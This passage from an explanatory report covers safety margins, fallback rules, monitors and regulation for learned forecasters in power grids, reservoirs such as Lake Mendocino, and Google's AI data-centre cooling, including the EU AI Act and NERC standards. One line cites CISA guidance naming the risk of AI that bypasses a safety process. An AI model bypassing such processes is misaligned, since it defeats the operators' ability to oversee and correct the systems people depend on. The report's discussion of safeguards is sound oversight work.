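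A second copy protects against a broken computer but not against an input that the software can't handle. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants, too, the main concern about shared causes of failure is a fault present in every copy of a program, and that the established defence is to use different designs. If the flight-planning system had first set aside the last plan it received and then handed over, the backup would probably have kept running. Engineers later added filters to stop such plans from reaching the software.

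Even different programs can share inputs or hardware. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety check using the same corrupted data as the planner can repeat the planner's error. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating-system crash can stop both the safety controller and the decision module, which is why the design in *S3A* puts them on a separate chip. A fallback can also worsen the original failure, as when load shedding in Texas cut power to gas sites.

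The fallback most independent of the main forecaster is often the least accurate. Reusing yesterday's values requires no weather feed, but it gives a poor forecast when a cold front arrives. An operator can therefore keep both a simple weather-based model for faults in the main forecaster and a cautious fixed schedule for days when the weather data are suspect.

### Fallbacks that are worse

A degraded forecaster may still be better than its replacement. As calculated earlier, a main forecast that has become 1,000 MW too low on average needs a margin of 2,645 MW. The fallback needs 2,961 MW, so the operator should keep the main forecast. If the main forecast's standard deviation has also risen to 1,500 MW, it needs 3,470 MW, and the operator should switch. AEMO's weekly test handles this correctly because it compares the two forecasts instead of checking only whether one has become worse.

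When a forecaster's inputs are unreliable, correcting them may work better than overriding its output. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways to protect drones with unreliable satellite navigation. Overriding the learned controller's actions did not measurably improve safety. Correcting its position data to allow for the worst case cut near collisions by 90 percent, because the controller could still use what it had learned about avoiding other aircraft. Similarly, if a temperature feed breaks, an operator should try another feed before abandoning the demand model.

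On the first day of a change, nobody knows how badly the main forecaster has degraded. The operator can add each forecaster's own margin to its forecast, for both the main forecaster and the fallback, and prepare for the higher total, which is 43,961 MW in the sizing example. This costs more on ordinary days, but it doesn't depend on switching forecasters at exactly the right time.

### Drills and parallel running

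Running the fallback every day alongside the main forecaster shows whether it still works and how large its errors are now. AEMO requires at least eight weeks of parallel running before it uses an owner's forecast in dispatch, with at least 95 percent of the forecasts arriving on time. It also asks owners who distrust their own forecast to keep sending it, marked as not for use, so that AEMO can monitor the system's reliability (*Participant Forecasting FAQ*, 2023). An operator also needs to test the fallback on past storms, because eight weeks in spring contain no hard freeze.

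Parallel running doesn't test the switchover or the people involved. In Britain, the main control centre had seven terminals for entering flight plans by hand, and staff at the second centre weren't trained to enter complete ones. Even a simulated drill at full traffic would have shown how little the manual system could handle.

Drills also have to be frequent to give strong evidence that a switch is reliable. If a switch works in all 12 monthly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A grid operator could learn more by running on the fallback for one ordinary day each month, with the larger margin in place. In the sizing example, the extra reserve would cost about $316,000 for each of those days, or $3.8 million a year.

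## Whether grid practice carries over to other infrastructure

A fallback rule would look much the same at a dam as in a grid control room, so it is tempting to copy the rest of grid practice too. The argument is that reserves make imperfect forecasts safe on a grid, so learned forecasters elsewhere should carry reserves as well. It depends on five premises about the place where the forecaster works:

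- Operators can measure the error and the margin in a common unit, as grids do in megawatts.
- Errors become visible soon after the forecast.
- Operators can buy slack when they need it.
- They can reduce service in steps, as grids do with load shedding.
- Someone other than the forecaster's owner decides how large the margin is.

Even grids meet these imperfectly. A megawatt in north Texas can't always reach Houston, and in February 2021 there was hardly any slack to buy. Other infrastructure varies much more:

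| Premise | Reservoir | Data-centre cooling | Fast protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Yes, volume of water | Partly, because temperature differs from rack to rack | No |
| Errors visible soon | Within days, but large floods are rare | Within minutes | Only when a fault occurs |
| Slack can be bought | Only by releasing water days ahead | Yes, with extra cooling | Not in time |
| Service reduced in steps | Yes, until the lake reaches the spillway | Yes, by slowing the computers | No |
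| Separate party sets the margin | Yes | Not at Google | Partly, through grid rules |

### Lake Mendocino

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, has to stay partly empty in winter to catch floods but should be nearly full by summer. The old rules limited winter storage to 68,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). Water reaches the spillway at 116,500 acre-feet, so the limit left a safety margin of 48,100 acre-feet for floods. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, released any water above the limit as quickly as it safely could, even when dry weather was forecast.

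Forecast-informed operation lets the Corps keep some of that water when no large storm is coming. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) compares four ways to do this. The simplest uses a single forecast of total inflow over the next five days. The winter limit is normally 79,400 acre-feet, but it drops to 68,400 if the forecast exceeds 15,000 acre-feet, and to 58,400 if the forecast exceeds 20,000. It rises again only when the forecast is 3,000 acre-feet below the trigger, so that operators don't keep switching back and forth.

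The other three rules use an ensemble of inflow forecasts for the next 15 days. A program calculates how full the lake would get under each forecast if the dam released nothing, then counts the forecasts in which the lake exceeds 111,000 acre-feet. If 8 out of 50 do so by the fifth day, and the rule allows 10 percent at that lead time, the program recommends a release large enough to bring the number down to 5.

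Jasperse and colleagues simulated the rules with reconstructed forecasts for 1985 to 2017 and with larger floods made by scaling up past storms. The table shows the changes from the old rule. A spill is water that runs over the spillway uncontrolled, and a 100-year spill has a 1 percent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year.

| Rule | Median storage on May 10 | 100-year spill | 500-year spill |
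|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, no fixed winter limit | +27% | −61% | −28% |
| Ensemble, limit of 80,050 acre-feet | +15% | −79% | −55% |
| Same, but refilling starts February 15 | +20% | −80% | −56% |
| Single five-day forecast | +18% | −61% | −30% |

All four rules stored more water and still spilled less, because they also drew the lake down further before a big storm. The rule with no fixed limit on how far operators could act on the forecast stored the most water, but it gave less flood protection because it reduced large spills less than the same method with a limit.

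Flood damage downstream hardly changed. Lake Mendocino and the larger Lake Sonoma together can hold back runoff from only 15 percent of the land that drains to Guerneville, the town with most of the expected damage.

The simulations probably make the rules look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because a program followed each one exactly. At the lake itself in 2020, operators needed approval to draw the water below the old limit from Sonoma Water, the local supplier, which would lose that water if the storm did not arrive. The reconstructed forecasts also generally underestimated inflows from December to March, which is the dangerous kind of error, though they were more reliable for the largest inflows.

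The Corps tried the second rule in the table during two winters. In February 2019, forecasters failed to predict that a storm would stall over the basin, so operators had less warning than usual. They managed the lake safely, but it ended that wet winter with no more water than it would have had under the old rule. The next winter was the third driest in 127 years, and the lake ended it with over 11,000 acre-feet (19 percent) more than it would have had under the old rule.

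On October 22, 2025, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers and its partners signed a permanent change to the water control manual for Coyote Valley Dam. According to UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir*, the change allows up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra storage at the Corps's discretion. Jasperse and colleagues had recommended an ensemble rule, but the Corps's *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update*, a notice about the draft, bases the extra storage on the single five-day forecast. Sonoma Water still runs the ensemble tool every day to support operators.

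In April 2026, a regional water official said the lake held 84,000 acre-feet and estimated that it would have held less than 68,000 without the new procedures, according to The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026). At Lake Sonoma, where the Corps has allowed a temporary version since 2023, the gain is about 19,000 acre-feet a year, or 8 percent. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from CW3E, the research centre that co-leads the work, reports a total gain of 130,500 acre-feet for both lakes since 2017. That figure is the sum of yearly gains, so the lakes never held that much extra water at once.

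These results may not transfer to other dams. Lake Mendocino's floods come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can follow across the Pacific. Rain forecasts are less accurate where thunderstorms bring most of the rain. The lake's inflow forecasts come mainly from conventional weather and river models, so the case is good evidence for the rules around a forecaster, but not for how a learned one would behave in a record storm.

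Two of the premises apply differently to a reservoir than to a grid. Surplus reserve on a grid mostly wastes money, but water released for a storm that never comes is no longer available in the summer. Reservoir operators also have to empty the space in advance. A release of 2,000 cubic feet per second removes about 4,000 acre-feet a day, so freeing the extra 11,650 acre-feet takes about three days. Even a perfectly accurate warning is mostly too late if it comes only one day ahead.

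### Cooling data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then chose the action predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits.

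Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the others against limits written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checked them again against its own limits. If the AI still broke a limit, the plant moved smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could take over at any time and return the plant to fixed rules, which need no learned forecast.

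Checking an action is easier than checking its result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes limits on actions, which software can guarantee, from limits on later sensor readings, which it can only predict. A fan speed is an action, but the temperature ten minutes later is a prediction, so the operator needs a margin in degrees:

margin = rate of warming × (time between checks + time until backup cooling works)

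Suppose a room warms by 0.5°C a minute when the cooling is inadequate, and backup cooling takes three minutes to work. With a check every five minutes, the room has to stay 4°C below its limit. Continuous monitoring, another of Google's safeguards, would reduce this margin to about 1.5°C. The room's average temperature can still hide one overheated rack. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a newer method that measures compliance rack by rack.

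Estimates of the savings vary. In 2016, Google reported a 40 percent cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that later researchers criticised this claim because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. Gamble and Gao report that savings under direct control rose from 12 to about 30 percent in nine months. They compared the plant with its own past performance, so changes in weather or computing load may explain part of the gain. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of 9 and 13 percent in live trials at two other facilities. A 2025 study of a learned controller in a working data centre found savings of 14 to 21 percent.

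There is much less evidence about safety. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the fallback took over, which is the number most useful to anyone copying the design. Later research suggests that correcting a controller's actions works better than only penalising it for overheating during training. In one study covered by *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a controller that learned by imitation and had its actions corrected afterwards broke temperature limits far less often than one trained with penalties. Penalties in training also failed for the neural networks that imitated grid dispatch. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) also argues for explicit safety checks, because operators would be reluctant to trust an optimiser they can't inspect.

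Cooling meets most of the premises well. Sensors reveal an error within minutes, and the only drawback of extra cooling is the energy it uses, as long as the equipment has spare capacity. Independence is the weak point, because Google owned both the forecaster and the building, and its own staff wrote the limits. Google has a reason to be careful because it pays for much of the damage if its servers overheat, but an outside customer has no way to check the margin.

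### Protection that acts in milliseconds

Protective equipment can clear a fault on a power line in under a tenth of a second, sooner than the fastest reserve in Texas can fully respond. If a relay responds wrongly to a fault, an operator can't call on a reserve in time to correct the error, and extra power wouldn't stop a short circuit from damaging equipment.

The safety margin has to be part of the design. Suppose a line carries at most 1,000 amperes in normal use, and the weakest short circuit draws 3,000. A relay set to trip at 1,700 has a margin of 700 amperes against tripping on ordinary load and 1,300 against missing a fault. An engineer can calculate both margins from the setting. A neural network that classifies the shape of the current may be more accurate on average, but it has no comparable setting from which to calculate a margin.

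Redundancy is another form of design margin. If three relays each miss 1 percent of faults independently, and the line disconnects when any two detect a fault, the group misses 0.03 percent. Three copies of one neural network would probably miss the same faults, in which case the group would still miss 1 percent.

Errors also stay hidden until a fault occurs. A relay must detect about 300 faults in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 percent, and one line may not have that many faults in a century. Laboratory tests can supply simulated faults, but only of the kinds that engineers anticipate. A learned model is safer in a role further from the trip decision, such as suggesting relay settings a day ahead, when an engineer has time to check them.

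### An illustrative specification for reservoir inflow

The specification below is an illustration for a learned forecaster that predicts five-day inflow at a reservoir the size of Lake Mendocino. No dam uses it, and its alarm and test thresholds are invented.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Error measure | Actual minus forecast inflow over five days, in acre-feet, with a separate record for forecasts above 10,000 |
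| Margin | Before a storm, empty space equal to the forecast plus the 99th percentile of past errors for similar forecasts; in winter, never less than 36,450 acre-feet |
| Monitor | Alarm if the predicted rain exceeds anything in the training data, if the forecast is 5,000 acre-feet from the National Weather Service's, or if a running sum of errors shows a bias |
| Fallback | Return to the old limit of 68,400 acre-feet, or lower if the Weather Service's forecast requires it; reinstate the forecaster after 30 days that include a storm it predicted at least as well |
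| Tests | Every October, a replay of all storms since 1985, scaled-up floods and two storms in a row; every year, a drill of the switch |
| Override | The Corps's duty engineer may release more water than the rule requires, within downstream limits; keeping more than it allows needs a second engineer's approval |

Suppose the forecast is 20,000 acre-feet and the 99th percentile of the error is 12,000. The sum, 32,000, is less than the minimum, so the lake can hold 80,050 acre-feet. If the two figures are 40,000 and 15,000, the lake has to fall to 61,500 before the storm. Releasing that much water at 2,000 cubic feet per second takes almost five days. If the storm appears in the forecast only three days ahead, operators have to release over 3,100 cubic feet per second, and the river downstream may not have room for it.

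The minimum exists because three decades of records contain too few large storms to estimate a 99th percentile well. Even the old margin was never meant to hold every flood. The dam's standard design flood has a volume of 98,400 acre-feet, about twice the old winter flood space.

### Do margins encourage risk?

A serious objection to safety margins is that people who know they have one may take more risk. They may run the system closer to its limit, or put up with a worse forecaster because the margin hides its errors.

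There is good evidence that operators run closer to the limit. The new rules at Lake Mendocino are meant to allow this, by letting stored water occupy up to a quarter of the winter flood space. Jasperse and colleagues propose increasing this share as forecasts improve. Gamble and Gao kept Google's system within a narrow operating range at first and planned to widen it as the technology matured. A margin that goes unused also starts to look wasteful. In Texas, the market monitor treated seven months without an emergency as evidence that ERCOT's reserve model overstated the risk.

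Using better forecasts this way isn't necessarily reckless. In simulation, Lake Mendocino stored more water and spilled less under the forecast-based rules. But a 100-year flood has only about a 10 percent chance of occurring in any ten winters, so actual operation can't yet confirm the simulated results for large floods.

The evidence that margins make operators accept worse forecasts is weaker. None of the grid emergencies described earlier began that way, and the Corps became more cautious after the poor forecast of February 2019. It was reluctant to allow earlier refilling the next winter, even though tests had shown that this would store more water. The steering committee also decided against making the rule with no fixed limit its first choice because operators didn't yet have enough confidence in it.

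The incentive does exist, though, when the forecaster's owner doesn't pay for the margin. In the earlier grid example, suppose the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1,000 to 1,200 MW. Keeping 95 percent coverage then takes another 329 MW of reserve, which costs customers about $29 million a year at $10 per megawatt per hour. Someone who watches only coverage won't notice the problem, because coverage stays on target. An operator can prevent this by scoring the forecaster without its margin, as Australia's operator does with wind and solar forecasts, and by charging the owner for the extra reserve.

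## What standards and laws require

If the owner of a forecaster doesn't bear the losses from its errors, a regulator may have to set rules. An outcome rule requires a result, such as a grid's recovery from a large trip within a set time, and leaves the method to the operator. A model rule governs the forecaster itself, including how its owner tests, changes and replaces it when it fails. North American grid operators work almost entirely under outcome rules. The European Union has adopted a model rule for AI in infrastructure, but the current draft guidance would exempt most electricity forecasters.

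### North American grid standards

NERC's standard TOP-002 requires operators to have a plan for the next day that addresses expected demand and reserve needs, but it doesn't set a forecasting method or level of accuracy. NERC's reserve standards, BAL-002 and BAL-003, don't govern how operators forecast demand either.

MOD-031 is the NERC standard that comes closest to a rule on forecasting. It lets planners ask for the assumptions and methods behind long-range demand forecasts, and for a comparison of last year's forecast peak with the actual one. It requires companies to explain their forecasts but doesn't require the forecasts to pass a test. Under these standards, an operator could replace a linear regression with a neural network without asking NERC.

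NERC regulates models of equipment. Texas RE notes that MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1 require plant owners to give planners verified models of how their generators behave. In its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved newer rules that also cover plants connected through power electronics, such as wind and solar farms. MOD-033 requires planners to compare their model of the grid with its actual behaviour at least once every two years. A regulator can therefore require people to check a model against reality without telling them which software to use.

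NERC's EOP-008 standard also requires operators to have backup functions running within two hours of losing their main control centre, and to test switching to the backup every year. This helps when the building or its computers fail, but not when a forecaster keeps running but produces wrong forecasts.

Retraining can also fall outside the rules on software changes. CIP-010, a NERC cybersecurity standard, requires operators to record how important control systems are configured and to authorise changes to that record. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor's model update can change a tool's behaviour without altering anything in the record. The same could happen when an operator retrains a demand forecaster, since its forecasts may change while the program's version number stays the same.

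NERC focused on AI's potential benefits for reliability in its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT is similarly hopeful about learned systems that recommend actions to operators at critical moments. None of the standards above sets an accuracy test for such recommendations.

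NERC's "AI" standards, which have recently made headlines, concern the data centres that run AI, not the use of learned forecasters in control. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the proposed rules would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC sent proposals to federal regulators in November.

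### When a forecaster is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains that this class includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which covers electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure.

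The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Software that only informs people or optimises costs is excluded. The system is also high-risk only if the organisation using it is one that its government has designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same forecaster could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator and exempt at a small local utility.

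AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page from the Commission's help service, gives examples:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast used to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes, supervised by a person | No | No direct link to harm |
| Warning of a likely power outage | No | One precaution among several |
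| Detection of unusual grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Detection of unusual grid data for a person to check | No | Only adds information to a decision |
| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Safety component of the water supply |

Separate protection is a weak reason to exempt demand forecasts for a power grid. Much of that protection is operating reserve, which operators often size from the forecaster's past errors, so the forecast and the reserve can fail together. The Commission acknowledges that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but it still exempts such forecasts.

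None of the examples is a model that sizes reserves. Such a model might count, because McCann FitzGerald's list of safety functions includes controlling another system that performs a safety function. An operator could argue that the model only recommends how much capacity to buy.

Monitors are even harder to classify. The two examples of detecting unusual grid data are nearly the same, because a person makes the decision in both. A monitor that warns operators not to trust a demand forecast could be high-risk even though the forecaster is exempt. An operator could then avoid the Act's duties by not installing the monitor, which is surely the wrong incentive.

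Eurelectric (2025), the European power industry association, asked the Commission to define the class narrowly and leave out "supportive or peripheral algorithms", which the draft guidelines largely do. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* predicts a final version by the end of 2026. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* says that even the final version will not be binding unless the EU's Court of Justice affirms it.

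### What the Act would demand

For a high-risk forecaster, Articles 14 and 15 of the Act contain the most relevant duties:

| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A level appropriate to the purpose, stated in the instructions with the measures used | The number, and how accurate the system must be in extreme weather |
| Robustness | As much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Which conditions to test |
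| Fallback plans | Nothing specific, but backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness | Whether to have one, and how fast it must take over |
| Human oversight | People who can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | How much time they need |

The Act has no equivalent of a coverage target or the N-1 criterion. A forecaster could comply by meeting its stated accuracy on average, even if its forecasts were badly wrong in a record cold spell, as long as the developer judged that level of accuracy appropriate and could convince a regulator if necessary.

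Some of the other duties suit forecasters well. Developers must use training data that are representative enough for the system's purpose and setting, which gives a regulator grounds to ask about winters missing from a forecaster's data. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort its future inputs. A similar problem arises when a demand forecast prompts customers to cut their use and the forecaster then learns from the lower demand.

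The EU AI Act requires users of a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which can be too short to investigate a long-running error. ERCOT's reserve error lasted almost seven months before it was disclosed, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the earliest ones by then. The Act also requires a report within two days of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. An error like ERCOT's would not have to be reported under this rule because it disrupted nothing.

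Developers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A grid operator that builds its own forecaster would therefore check its own work, the same weakness Google's cooling system had. The threat of a penalty may make the operator check more carefully. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act What Energy Executives Should Know Before August 2026* puts the maximum penalty at €15 million or 3 percent of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

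These duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to December 2, 2027, without changing the duties on risk management, data and human oversight. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* attributes the delay to missing technical standards and guidelines, and to the lack of a supervisor in some countries. Energy law and existing technical safety requirements apply in the meantime.

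The postponement also widens an exemption for older systems. McCann FitzGerald notes that a system already in use before December 2, 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities don't get this exemption, but have until August 2030 to comply. Monthly retraining with new data probably isn't a significant design change, so a private company could install a forecaster in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new requirements.

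### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, such as the valves of a water plant. On December 3, 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, issued joint guidance on using AI in these systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

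The guidance treats AI failures as both a safety and a security problem. CISA names two risks in particular: models of a physical process that drift over time, and AI that bypasses a safety process. An error monitor is meant to catch drift. CISO Insights' *Secure by Design* describes the guidance's four principles as ranging from understanding such risks to building in oversight and failsafe practices.

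This comes much closer than NERC's standards to recommending a monitor and a fallback rule. But it is guidance, so operators are not legally required to follow it.

### New York's inquiry

As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities on September 17, 2026 to report which AI systems they use. The order opened an inquiry and made no findings about particular systems, although it is sometimes called an audit. The first inventories were due on November 16. After that, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

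The order defines AI to include any machine-based system that makes predictions for a human-defined goal, so a learned demand forecaster clearly counts. Utility Dive reports that utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. Those frameworks mostly concern how an organisation manages AI, so a utility could do well in that comparison without knowing how its forecaster performs at −10°C.

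The commission's reasons combine concerns about several technologies. It lists hallucinations, which are false statements produced by generative models, alongside bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Brittleness is the main worry for a forecaster that works in ordinary weather and fails outside it. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that AI had already brought some benefits to New Yorkers but also carried risks.

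The utilities said little about forecasting in their public replies. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it uses AI to improve customer service, find possible equipment problems early and strengthen inspections and mapping. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance.

The inquiry will probably not cover the most important grid forecasts, because it applies to utilities. The New York Independent System Operator, which answers mainly to federal regulators, forecasts demand for the whole state and buys the state's reserves.

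### Outcome rules or model rules

Supporters of outcome rules argue that operators know their own systems better than regulators do. In February 2021, ERCOT's staff used several demand models instead of only their usual one. A rule tying them to one approved model could have prevented this. In E3's test on California data, a learned method covered more errors than the old one with a smaller average margin, so a law requiring the old method would have made the grid less safe and more expensive.

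Regulation is also slow compared with machine learning. ERCOT retrains its models of large flexible customers every day. According to NERC's *MSPPTF White Paper* (2025), the board set up a task force because it wanted standards written fast enough to keep up with new risks. The EU had to postpone the duties it had set before they applied, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

An outcome rule works especially well when outcomes are frequent. AEMO's weekly test of wind and solar forecasts depends only on their errors. A week contains 2,016 five-minute intervals, so the test usually detects a poor forecaster, at least in the weather of that week.

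When failures are rare, a short period without one is weak evidence that reserves are adequate. A regulator who looked only at emergencies would have found nothing wrong with ERCOT's reserves in early 2026. A grid that averages one emergency every two years still has a 22 percent chance of going three years without one.

An accuracy record can miss the same kind of weakness. In the cyclone experiment, only a test on strong storms showed that one model was weaker, and an operator has no duty to run such a test if the law requires only a record of past accuracy.

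Regulators have already accepted this argument for power plants. After the 2021 storm, they required owners to prepare for the cold rather than relying on penalties for plants that froze, because penalizing a plant after it fails does not help the people left without heat.

A badly designed rule for forecasting models would produce mostly paperwork. The approvals of ERCOT's 2026 method, for example, did not cover the program that contained the faults. A useful rule would require tests of the program that operators run, such as trying it on made-up data with a known answer and on a storm worse than any in the training data, and practicing the switch to the fallback. A regulator could require these tests without choosing a type of model or approving each retraining.

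An outcome rule like Australia's is probably enough for forecasts a few minutes ahead, with ordinary reserves to cover the remaining errors. The case for required tests is much stronger for a model that sets the size of the reserve, because its errors can go unnoticed until the reserve is needed.

Either approach requires records of the inputs, the forecast and the version of the model that produced it. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that outputs nobody can audit are already limiting the use of AI at utilities. Better records would therefore help utilities as well as regulators.
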